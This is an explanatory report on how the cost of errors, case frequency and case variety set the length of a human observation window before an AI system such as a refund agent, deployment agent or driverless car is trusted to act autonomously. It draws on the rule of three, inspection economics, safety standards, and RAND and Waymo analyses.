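# How risk, case frequency and case variety determine how long an AI system must be observed before it is trusted with autonomous decisions

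## What it means to observe an AI system before trusting it

Before an organisation lets an AI system make decisions on its own, it usually has people check the system's decisions for a while. The observation window is the period, or the number of cases, over which they do this. A case is a single decision, such as whether to grant a refund or renew a prescription. When the window ends, someone must decide whether the system may act without approval.

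OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* names approving customer refunds as a task that suits an agent, because refund requests require judgement and involve exceptions that fixed rules handle badly. An agent is a system that uses a language model to take actions through other software. For large refunds, the guide advises human oversight "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". It does not quantify that confidence, so a manager following it would not know whether to observe fifty refunds or fifty thousand.

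### The stages of handover

In shadow mode, the system makes decisions on live requests, and software records them without carrying them out. Staff keep approving and refusing refunds without seeing the system's decisions, and someone later compares the two sets. Hospitals call this a silent trial. NHS hospitals began with one when they tried out software for spotting signs of lung cancer on chest X-rays, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. Radiologists did not see the output during the silent trial, so it could not delay a patient's care or sway a diagnosis.

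Unlike a laboratory test, observation shows how a system performs on cases as they arrive in practice. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) shows how much this can matter. The team had trained a model to tell from ultrasound images whether an infant's swollen kidney would need surgery. On a fifth of the original images, held back for testing, the model scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 means it always ranks a kidney that needs surgery above one that does not, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. On live patients, between August and December 2020, it scored 0.50, and at the threshold the team had chosen, it flagged every kidney. The live patients were younger than the earlier ones and more often had the obstruction in the right kidney, but adjusting for age and side had almost no effect. Most of the problem was the file format. The training images were JPEGs and the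 new ones were PNGs, and when the team re-saved the new images as JPEGs, the score rose to about 0.85. No doctor had acted on any of the bad predictions in the meantime.

Shadow mode cannot show the effects of a decision. If the system would have refused the lamp refund but the clerk granted it, nobody learns how the customer would have reacted to a refusal. The software that turns a decision into a payment also goes untested. GitHub's guidance for automating work on software projects, *Safe Rollout*, has a separate step for this, confusingly called "shadow evaluation", in which the system makes real changes to a stand-in target. In the same guidance, GitHub tells teams to save each prediction at the moment of decision rather than reconstruct it from logs later, which is sound advice for a refund desk too.

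In supervised operation, the system's decisions take effect only after a person approves them or while a person stands ready to take over. The clerk now sees a proposed $40 refund with a reason, and clicks yes or no. The shop can learn how often clerks overrule the system, how long a check takes, and whether the money reaches the right card exactly once. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to assess clinical AI, makes a similar distinction between silent evaluation, which detects drift in the model without affecting patients' care, and studies in which doctors see the output, which measure how it changes their decisions and their patients' outcomes. Only the second kind can expose automation bias, the habit of accepting whatever the machine proposes. That habit also weakens the evidence, because a clerk who has already seen the system's answer is a less reliable check on it than one who has not.

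In autonomous operation, the system's decision takes effect without a person approving it first. A customer may receive a refund within seconds, and staff learn that it was wrong from a later audit or complaint. Some effects can be observed only in autonomous operation, such as whether customers submit more doubtful claims once they realize that no person reads them.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use a finer scale, with five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help, while an observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. An approver signs off only consequential actions and problems that the agent cannot solve by itself. The agent does everything else without approval, although the name "approver" suggests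 supervised operation. If a shop's clerks approve refunds above $500 and the system pays the rest, the system is already handling most cases autonomously.

The main claim in Feng and colleagues' essay is that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. Developers can build even a very capable agent to ask before every action. An observation window depends on this separation, because the organization using the system gives it less authority than it may be able to handle until there are grounds to give it more.

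### Where the window starts and stops, and what to count

Laboratory testing comes before the observation window and uses stored cases, which developers can rerun as often as they like. Monitoring comes after the window, when decisions already take effect without approval and people review them for signs that something has changed. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* sets out such a sequence for software that helps doctors choose heart-rhythm drugs. Developers first test the model on past data, then on data from other places and times. They then do a silent run on live patients, which should also record how often data are missing and how often the model cannot handle a patient. The next steps are an early study with clinicians, a randomised trial, and surveillance for as long as the model stays in use. An observation window in the sense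 used here would cover the silent run, the clinician study and the trial, although in this scheme a doctor still writes the prescription at the end.

Nobody has settled how long a silent trial should last. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines such trials as testing in the intended clinical setting without affecting care. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that the review found a lack of clear guidelines and huge variation in how hospitals run the trials and what they measure.

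Months are a poor measure of evidence because the number of cases in a month varies widely between settings. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a silent deployment at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London that covered 1,052 admissions in the first six months of 2024. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* (2013) gives the example of a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds and has seen no harm after six months and 100 patients. Both periods lasted six months, but the first included about ten times as many cases. A refund desk that receives 5,000 requests a day, spread evenly around the clock, would pass 1,052 in about five hours. Stating the observation period in cases makes it comparable across all three settings. Calendar time still matters somewhat, because certain kinds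 of case occur only at certain times of year.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has made n decisions in its observation window and all of them were right. Its true error rate, p, may still be above zero, because a system that makes occasional errors can get n decisions right in a row. But an error-free record makes high values of p hard to believe.

The chance that any one decision is right is 1 − p. The chance that n independent decisions are all right is (1 − p)^n. To find the error rate at which a clean run would be a 1-in-20 event, set this equal to 5%:

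(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n independent cases show no error, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), for small medical trials, and 3/n stays close to it.

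| Clean cases | Upper limit by 3/n | Exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.19% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.299% |

With very few cases the shortcut is too pessimistic. For 10 clean cases it gives 30%, while the exact figure is 26%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it for more than 30 cases. They were writing for surgeons, some of whom claimed zero deaths or even zero complications in their series of keyhole operations, and argued that a complication that has not happened yet may still happen. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and its origin is unknown.

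To plan an observation window with this rule, those responsible first choose a tolerable error rate, the highest share of wrong decisions they will accept for this kind of case. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the number of cases they need to observe without an error, which is 300 for a rate of 1% and 3,000 for 0.1%. For 99% confidence, they divide about 4.6 by the rate instead of 3.

### What the 95% refers to

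The 95% describes the reliability of the procedure. If a hundred shops each watched 300 refunds handled by a system whose true error rate was exactly 1%, about five would see no errors and wrongly conclude that their system's error rate was below 1%. Requiring 300 cases without an error also rejects some good systems. About 26% of systems that err once in a thousand cases would fail the test, even though their error rate is well below 1%.

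The 95% in the result is how often the method succeeds, which is known before any data come in. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* uses the term "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy" for treating that figure, once the data are in, as the probability that this particular system errs less than 1% of the time. Calculating that probability also requires a prior, meaning how likely each error rate seemed before the window opened.

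Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, showed how much the prior can affect the upper limit. If a person initially considers every error rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, the 95% upper limit after n cases without an error is 3/(n + 1), almost the same as under the rule of three. But few people start out knowing so little. In the paper's example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent, a substance that makes organs show up on scans, and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the upper limit at 1.8%, but radiologists know that the old agent causes such a reaction in about 15 patients in 10,000. With a prior centred on that rate, the upper limit falls to 0.11%, and the best estimate for the next patient is 0.022%.

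3/n is an upper bound on the error rate, and treating it as an estimate can do harm. Winkler and colleagues came to the subject through Smith's newborn daughter, who was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using 3/13,000 as the test's false-alarm rate gave her a just under 2% chance of having the disorder, while using their best estimate of the rate gave about 5%. The upper bound seemed cautious, but it understated her risk. A shop that used 3/n to forecast its yearly losses from wrong refunds would make the same kind of mistake, though it would overestimate the losses.

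### The assumptions underneath

Even the modest interpretation of the 95% holds only if all the assumptions behind the calculation are correct, as *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* stresses. The rule of three relies on four assumptions.

The derivation multiplies 1 − p by itself n times, which is valid only if the cases are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not help predict the outcome of the next. The first silent trial that Kwong and colleagues ran contained 523 kidney observations from only 150 patients, which is less information than 523 unrelated infants would have given. The system also has to stay the same during and after the window, future cases have to resemble past ones, and somebody has to notice every error. A refund that went to a fraudster looks exactly like a proper one until someone investigates. *Systematic reviews of adverse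 effects* suggests that anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects were seen" should ask how thorough the search was, and how many patients the researchers studied for how long. The same questions apply to a dashboard that shows no wrong refunds.

### Two tasks compared

Three factors determine how long the observation period must be. The severity of an error determines what error rate is tolerable, and therefore how many error-free cases must be observed. Case frequency, the number of cases that arrive per day, week or year, determines how long it takes to observe that many. Case variety, meaning how many kinds of case there are and how unevenly they occur, limits how far an error-free record on some cases is evidence about the rest.

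Two hypothetical tasks show how much the required observation time can vary (the calculations are this report's own). A large retailer receives 5,000 refund requests a day, around the clock, and will accept an error rate of 1%. It needs to observe 300 cases without an error, which takes 86 minutes, though refunds from 86 minutes of one morning may not be representative of a whole year. A drug manufacturer decides about twice a month whether to recall a batch and will accept an error rate of 0.1%. It needs to observe 3,000 cases without an error, which would take 125 years.

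The stricter error rate accounts for only a factor of ten in that gap. The rest, a factor of about 76,000, comes from how rarely recall decisions arise. If the manufacturer accepted the retailer's 1% error rate, it would still have to observe the system for twelve and a half years.

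## How the cost of an error sets the number of cases

The tolerable error rates above, 1% for refunds and 0.1% for drug recalls, were assumptions. To justify them, a manager has to know how much an error matters. Engineers commonly define risk as the probability of an error multiplied by the damage it does. A system that wrongly pays one $40 refund in every hundred requests carries a risk of 40 cents per request. A system that misdirects one $200,000 transfer in every 500,000 carries the same risk per transfer, although it errs 5,000 times less often.

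### What goes into the damage

The cost of an error depends heavily on whether it can be undone, as well as on the sum at stake. A shop that wrongly refuses a refund can pay it the next day. A bank that sends $200,000 to the wrong account may get back all of it or none, so its expected loss is the amount it fails to recover on average, plus the cost of trying to recover it.

Damage also grows with the time an error goes unnoticed. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) describes what happens when a faulty component gets past a factory's receiving desk. If workers find it during assembly, it disrupts their work. If it turns up in the final test, someone may have to take the finished product apart. If nobody finds it, it may harm a customer.

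A fault in software also repeats until someone notices it. Suppose a refund system handles 5,000 requests a day and starts to pay 1% of them wrongly, losing $40 each time. If the shop takes a week to notice, it loses $14,000. Koopman and Widen (2024) describe the same danger in driverless cars in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*. Because every vehicle has the same computer driver, a defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdraws it.

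The person who suffers from an error is often not the one who decides how many cases to check. When a system wrongly refuses a $40 refund, the customer loses money and the shop gains it unless the customer complains. A shop that counted only its own losses would therefore have little reason to check refusals. Koopman and Widen call the equivalent problem on the roads risk transfer. They imagine driverless cars that halve total deaths but harm only children getting on or off school buses, and they doubt that the public would accept this. Average damage doesn't show such a shift, so those responsible need a separate figure for each group that errors could hurt.

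### When checking stops paying

Suppose that checking one case costs c, that an uncaught error costs L, and that the system errs at rate p. Without checks, the expected loss per case is p × L. With a checker who catches everything, the loss is zero and the cost is c. Checking therefore pays as long as p × L is greater than c, and stops paying when

p < c/L

The statistician W. Edwards Deming used the same ratio to decide whether a factory should inspect the parts it buys. In Baudin's account of Deming's rule, the factory should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is above the ratio, and none if it is below.

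The factory can count its defective parts, but the user of a new AI system does not know p. By the rule of three, n cases without an error put an upper limit of about 3/n on p, and that limit falls to c/L when

n = 3L/c

If a clerk's check costs $2 and a wrong refund costs $40, the break-even error rate is 2/40, or 5%, and the shop needs about 60 cases without an error. If a wrong transfer costs a bank $200,000, the same $2 check gives a break-even rate of one in 100,000, and the bank needs about 300,000 cases without an error.

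The checks in an error-free window always cost 3L in total, as much as three uncaught errors. That is $120 for the shop and $600,000 for the bank. The cost of a single check doesn't affect the total, because halving it doubles the number of checks worth making.

The factor of 3 comes from requiring 95% confidence, and a shop that only wants to minimise its average costs might settle for less and stop sooner. Baudin applies Laplace's rule of succession to shipments of parts. If every error rate seemed equally likely at the start, the rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next case is wrong after n cases without an error. That chance falls to the break-even rate after 18 refunds, or after about 100,000 transfers. A shop could reasonably stop there because it can absorb an occasional $40 loss, but a bank has more reason to keep observing until it has 95% confidence.

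Observation may also have to continue indefinitely. Emmanuel Papadakis, a quality engineer, compared Deming's rule with practice in several manufacturing cases and found that companies had followed it and saved money by inspecting everything where the rule required it. Deming wanted companies to improve their processes until they could stop inspecting, but in several of the cases this did not happen over a long period, and full inspection remained necessary indefinitely. The rule also relies on continuous monitoring of the process to prevent batches made while something was wrong from reaching inspection.

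### What the formula leaves out

Inspectors miss some errors. *Statistically and economically based attribute acceptance sampling models with inspection errors* (1974), a dissertation on quality control, notes that assuming error-free inspection simplifies the calculations but ignores considerable evidence to the contrary.

Suppose the clerk catches only half of the wrong refunds. Each $2 check then prevents half as much loss, so checking pays for itself only above an error rate of 10%, instead of 5%. If the clerk finds nothing wrong in 60 cases, the shop can put the rate of errors the clerk can catch below 5%, and the total rate below 10%. The shop still needs only 60 cases before it stops checking, but that is because its checks are poor, and as many as one refund in ten may be wrong. To show that the true rate is below 5%, it would need 120 cases.

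L is also harder to estimate for an AI system than for a factory part. According to SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material*, Deming's rule assumes, among other things, that the factory tests the finished product before shipping it and that a defective part makes the product fail the test. An autonomous system's decisions usually get no such final test, so L has to include whatever happens to the customer after a wrong one. Even for factory parts, Baudin objects that most of the cost of accepting a defective one is damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to quantify.

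The derivation also compares the system with perfect decisions, while the real alternative may be a person who makes mistakes. If a bank clerk decides each transfer alone, at a cost of c and with an error rate of h, the clerk costs c + h × L per transfer and the system costs p × L. The system is then the cheaper choice when

p < h + c/L

If clerks misdirect one transfer in 10,000, the break-even rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to 11 in 100,000, and the number of error-free cases required falls from 300,000 to about 27,000. This formula applies only if the clerk would otherwise decide alone. If a clerk could check the system's proposals instead, the bank must compare autonomous operation with that arrangement, which may be better than either the clerk or the system alone.

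### Severity levels in safety standards

Some harms have no agreed price, and many people would refuse to put a price on a death. Safety standards instead set a maximum failure rate based on the severity of the harm.

The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that protect people from danger, for example by closing a valve when the pressure in a tank rises too high. It has four safety integrity levels. To choose one, engineers can consider how badly a failure would hurt people, how often they are exposed to the danger, and whether they could escape it. For a safety function that has to act no more than about once a year, each level limits the probability that the function fails when needed. The last column applies the rule of three to the upper end of each range.

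| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 30 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 30,000 |

Each level is ten times as strict as the one below it and takes ten times as many cases to demonstrate. By break-even rate alone, the $40 refund belongs in level 1 and the $200,000 transfer is at the strictest end of level 4. Showing that an emergency valve that acts once a year meets level 4 would take 30,000 years. Engineers therefore rely heavily on other evidence, and for software the standard consists largely of requirements for designing, reviewing and testing it.

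Carmakers use a related standard, ISO 26262, in which engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often drivers are exposed to it, and how easily they can keep control. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) states that safety in the car industry usually means the "absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase based on a chain of definitions in this standard. The paper argues that this kind of definition needs rethinking for vehicles without a human supervisor. The standard's third rating depends on a driver keeping control, and these vehicles have no driver.

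### When the system makes mistakes

The system has made no errors so far during the window. If it makes one, the shop can continue but will need more cases to reach the same confidence.

When errors are rare and independent, the probability of seeing at most a given number of errors depends only on the expected number, n × p. The probability of seeing at most one is e^(−np) × (1 + np). Setting this equal to 5%, as in the derivation of the rule of three, gives n × p ≈ 4.7. The same method gives the figures for two and three errors.

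| Errors seen | n × p | Cases for a 5% limit | Cases for a 1% limit | Cases for a limit of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 60 | 300 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 94 | 470 | 470,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 126 | 630 | 630,000 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 156 | 780 | 780,000 |

One wrong refund adds 34 cases to the shop's observation window, which a busy desk handles in less than a morning, while one misdirected transfer adds 170,000 cases to the bank's.

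A shop that extends the observation window after each error gives the system several chances to pass. If the true error rate is exactly at the limit, and the shop stops as soon as the record satisfies any row of the table, it will approve the system about 11% of the time instead of 5%. The shop can avoid this by deciding before observation begins how many errors it will allow.

### Testing a published promotion rule

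*AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) proposes thresholds for giving an AI agent more authority over software releases. The agent uses test results and performance data to make decisions such as whether to release a new version or return to the old one. At first it only makes recommendations. After 30 decisions with 85% accuracy, it may propose actions for a person to approve. After 50 actions with 90% agreement from the people approving them, it may act alone within narrow limits, such as withdrawing a new version that has reached no more than 20% of traffic. After 100 deployments with a 95% success rate and no policy violations, it has full authority, though people keep an off-switch and audit it continuously.

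The paper gives no reason for the thresholds of 30, 50 and 100 cases. The binomial distribution, which gives the probability of any number of errors in a fixed number of cases, shows how much each threshold establishes about the system's error rate.

| Threshold | Errors allowed | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 85% accuracy over 30 decisions | 4 | 28% |
| 90% agreement over 50 actions | 5 | 20% |
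| 95% success over 100 deployments | 5 | 10% |
| No policy violations over 100 deployments | 0 | 3% |

An agent that is wrong a quarter of the time would pass the 30-decision test about one time in ten. That does little harm, because a person still approves every action at the next stage. The 50-action test matters more, because the agent can act without approval once it passes. That test also counts how often approvers agree with the agent rather than how often it is correct, so approvers who click yes out of habit would help a poor agent pass.

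To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of deployments succeed, the agent would need 59 deployments without a failure, or 208 with five failures. The final threshold does not guarantee that success rate, though people could easily read it that way. Baudin describes the same misunderstanding in factories, where many people take the "acceptable quality limit" of an inspection plan for the worst quality that can get through. A plan with a limit of 1% may pass half of the batches in which 10% of the parts are defective.

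In the paper's results table, 8.5% of changes failed under the old pipeline, in which people approved releases. The 10% upper limit does not rule out an agent that fails more often than this. An agent with the same 8.5% failure rate would have about a 14% chance of getting at least 95 of 100 deployments right.

Whether a 10% limit is good enough depends on c/L. Baqar and colleagues report that the old pipeline took 65 minutes on average to recover from a failure. If one engineer's time were the only loss, a 10% chance of losing 65 minutes would be an expected loss of about six and a half minutes, and any check that took longer would be worth dropping. But the program in their case study served about 5,000 users at once, and their lost time belongs in L too. The paper takes severity into account elsewhere, for example by requiring human approval for destructive operations when responding to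 incidents, but its promotion thresholds are the same for minor and severe mistakes.

The case study, whose results the paper describes as anonymised or simulated, provides little evidence about whether the thresholds work. It ended after eight weeks, before the stage of full authority, so nobody tried the 100-deployment test. People overrode the agent at a rate of 12.6% according to the results table, but 14.3% according to the text. If the rate was similar during the two weeks when people approved each action, the agent would have missed the 90% agreement it needed, yet the team moved it to the next stage on schedule.

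Meeting a threshold of zero violations in 100 deployments is also weak evidence on its own, because up to 3% of deployments could still involve a forbidden action, such as releasing a program with a known critical security flaw. Safety here does not depend on the record, because separate software blocks such actions whatever the agent proposes.

### The cost of waiting

A long observation window can itself cause harm. If people err at rate h and the system at a lower rate p, leaving the decisions to people adds an expected loss of (h − p) × L per case. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, makes this argument about driverless cars. It compares releasing the cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

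The model behind the comparison estimates yearly road deaths with and without driverless cars, using the user's assumptions about how quickly the cars will spread and improve. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) lists the other inputs, which include the growth in miles driven, changes in the safety of ordinary cars, and how far owners can upgrade driverless cars after buying them.

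RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares releasing self-driving cars early with waiting until they are nearly perfect, across 500 scenarios. Early release saves more lives in the short term in most scenarios, and over the long term in all of them. In one scenario, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, improve to about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of miles driven after 40 years. They save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold the cars back until they are nearly perfect in 2040. Drivers then adopt them faster, reaching 80% of miles in 30 years, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

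Much of that gap comes from the assumption that the cars improve by driving more miles. Those released early therefore become nearly perfect in 2035, five years before the strict policy allows any on sale. If developers could improve the cars as fast without releasing them widely, waiting would cause far fewer extra deaths. RAND considers this implausible, and finds that even then waiting would at best lead to about as many deaths as early release.

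Kalra did not conclude that regulators should approve any car that beats the average driver. She told RAND that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry, and that the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better and nearly perfect. She also said there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given threshold. RAND disclosed that her spouse had co-founded Nuro, a driverless vehicle company, and stated that he had no influence on the research.

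The early-release scenario did not happen. Cars that can drive without a human ready to take over were still mainly in commercial fleets in December 2025, according to *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues. But the paper makes a similar argument about delay. It counts 39,345 deaths on American roads in 2024, or about 108 a day, and describes the accumulating harm as a result of not introducing new safety technology. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues work for the driverless-taxi company Waymo, so they have an interest in faster adoption.

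Their airbag example supports releasing an imperfect device. They cite estimates that airbags killed 320 people before 2009, and that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives in the United States between 1975 and 2017. Manufacturers learned from the deaths and changed the design. The estimates cover different periods, but the benefit is so much larger than the harm that this hardly matters. A driverless car that is 10% safer than a human driver would have a far smaller margin of benefit over harm.

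Zipper (2026), writing for Bloomberg, is sceptical of the claim that regulations holding back driverless cars are in effect killing people. Koopman and Widen doubt that a 10% advantage over human drivers would justify release, among other reasons because the comparison can be wrong by more than 10%. The statistics for human drivers cover cars that are 12 years old on average and include driving in snow and drunk driving, while a new driverless taxi may work only in good weather on city streets. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest.

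New safety equipment can also mask poor driving by the computer. Suppose every driverless car has automatic emergency braking and most older cars do not. The driverless fleet could then have 10% fewer deaths even if the computer drives worse than a person would in the same car. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy, and cite Noah Goodall's analysis of a driving-automation feature that needs human supervision. Among its early adopters, the estimated crash rate was 11% higher with the feature on than with it off, although the cars still did much better than the average American vehicle.

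They also object to how early release distributes harm over time. If cars are not yet as safe as human drivers, today's road users bear the extra risk so that later ones can benefit from what the developers learn. This objection applies to releasing cars before they match human drivers, which some enthusiasts defend. It is weaker against RAND's policy, under which the cars are already slightly safer on average, unless the remaining harm falls on different people.

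The choice of threshold also affects how much evidence is needed, which makes RAND's policy difficult to apply. If clerks at a refund desk are wrong 3% of the time, a system that makes 10% fewer errors would need about 9,000 observed cases to have a roughly even chance of being shown, with 95% confidence, to be better than the clerks. A system that makes a tenth as many errors as the clerks would need only about 160 cases, with at most one error, and would pass about 92% of the time. The numbers are far larger for fatal crashes, and RAND had already concluded in an earlier study that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence.

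In Science News' *When it comes to self-driving cars, what's safe enough?*, Koopman argues on similar grounds that driverless cars should be perhaps ten times safer than the average person before release, to leave room for errors in the safety estimate. Kalra replies that reaching that level could take a long time and that many people could die in the meantime. A large margin shortens the test but doesn't reduce the years of development before a system can pass it.

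The loss from those years of supervision depends on how many cases the system can handle during them. At a refund desk, clerks can approve the system's proposals from the first day, so customers get most of the benefit and the delay costs the shop $2 a case. Supervised driverless cars each need a trained person on board, which keeps the fleet small and leaves nearly all journeys to ordinary drivers. RAND's argument is strongest for tasks like driving, where supervision limits a better system to a small share of the cases.

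## How case frequency turns that number into time

The refund desk needs about 60 error-free cases and the bank about 300,000. The time this takes depends on case frequency. If the desk receives 5,000 requests a day, it gets through 60 in about 17 minutes. If the bank sends 1,000 of its $200,000 transfers a day, it needs about 300 days.

### Cases, tests and outcomes

Most cases can't expose the error people fear, so the observation time is the required number of cases divided by the frequency of those that can. Suppose the shop worries mainly about paying fraudsters, and one request in 200 is fraudulent. An honest request doesn't test whether the system can spot fraud, so only 25 of the desk's 5,000 daily requests are useful tests. To show that the system pays fewer than 1% of fraudulent requests, the shop needs 300 of them, which take 12 days to arrive.

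The division also assumes that people learn at once whether a decision was right. If investigators need 30 days to establish that a request was fraudulent, they reach a verdict on the 300th on day 42. The full calculation is

T = n/(f × s) + D

where n is the number of error-free tests required, f is the case frequency, s is the share of cases that test the dangerous error, and D is the delay until the outcome is known. The shop can raise f by running the trial in more branches, but extra branches do nothing to D.

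In lending, D can make up almost the whole wait. Suppose a lender wants to show that fewer than 1% of the loans its system approves will default within a year. It needs 300 loans with no defaults in that time. At 100 loans a week, it takes three weeks to make them and another 52 for the last one to complete its year. Lending ten times as fast would save less than three weeks out of 55. Many loans also run for several years and can default in the last one, so a first year without default is only part of the outcome. Nobody finds out whether refused applicants would have repaid, so wrongful refusals are never detected.

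The lender could instead count missed first payments, which show up within weeks, but it would have to assume that they predict defaults. People who assess driverless cars make a similar compromise when they count crashes because deaths are too rare.

### Why cheap, frequent decisions pass sooner

In the previous section, the number of error-free cases needed to justify dropping a check was 3L/c, where L is the cost of an uncaught error and c the cost of a check. If every case is a useful test and outcomes are known at once, the time needed is

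T = 3L/(c × f)

A higher error cost and a lower case frequency therefore multiply the wait. If an error costs 100 times as much, the task comes up a hundredth as often, and a check costs the same, the wait is 10,000 times as long. Decisions with expensive errors are often rare, which is why the wait is so much longer for drug recalls than for refunds.

Low-impact tasks have a further advantage if their errors surface early and people can undo them. A customer who doesn't get a refund will often complain within days, and the shop can then pay. Until outcomes arrive, though, every decision adds to the possible damage. The lender above makes 5,200 loans before the first one completes its year. If the system approves bad borrowers, the lender will by then have made a year's worth of bad loans that it can't easily take back.

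### Counting miles without a death

For cars, the usual unit is the mile. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), the earlier RAND study, Kalra and Paddock treated each mile as a case and used the same calculation as the rule of three. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

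The table gives the main results. Its times assume a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, after a clean run | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
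| Its own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The second row is much larger than the first because estimating a rate requires observing failures. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a rate to within 20% requires (1.96/0.2)², or 96, failures. At the human rate, 96 deaths occur over 8.8 billion miles. The third row is the distance a fleet 20% safer than human drivers must cover to have an 80% chance of proving that it is safer. At half that distance, about 5 billion miles, the chance would be 50%. For a fleet that is 5% safer, the requirement rises to 215 billion miles.

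Lowering the confidence level reduces the required distance, but it remains long. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components, and at that level the first figure in the table falls from 275 million miles to about 64 million. The death rate among human drivers can also change during a long test. The American rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a fleet that took decades to match the old figure might still be worse than the drivers around it.

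Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. The distances they calculated still hold, but the times depended on a small fleet. When they wrote, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009. That project became Waymo, which reports that its cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week (Waymo, 2026). At that pace, 275 million miles would take about 16 months, but 11 billion would take more than 50 years.

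Waymo reached this frequency by letting its cars drive without a person at the wheel, after it had decided that they were safe enough. It would probably never have accumulated that mileage during an observation window with a trained driver in every car, so the conclusion about testing before release still stands.

### What 271 million miles can show

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from 220.6 million at the end of March. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. By that measure, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, 82% fewer that set off an airbag in any vehicle, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or a death. They had about three crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, while human drivers would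 have had about 58.

All three reductions are statistically significant, so chance alone is unlikely to explain them. When Waymo divides the airbag crashes by type, the evidence is stronger for some types than for others.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 12 | 241 | Yes |
| Front-to-rear | 34 | 57 | Yes |
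| Single vehicle | 0 | 54 | Yes |
| Secondary crash | 19 | 30 | No |
| Between vehicles side by side | 3 | 23 | Yes |
| Head-on | 9 | 13 | No |

The head-on figure is still uncertain after 271 million miles, because few such crashes occurred and the difference is modest. Side-by-side crashes are also uncommon, but the difference is large enough to make the result clear. The reductions in crashes that injure someone are significant for both pedestrians (7 against an expected 93) and cyclists (9 against an expected 65).

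Most Waymo crashes reflect other people's driving. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article in Understanding AI, reviewed the company's reports on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them. The article found only one crash in which a moving Waymo hit another vehicle or a pedestrian and might plausibly bear some responsibility. That Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica after braking from 17 miles per hour to 6. Anyone measuring only the errors of Waymo's software would have far fewer events to work with than the crash totals suggest, although a Waymo that stops in the wrong place can also cause other people's crashes.

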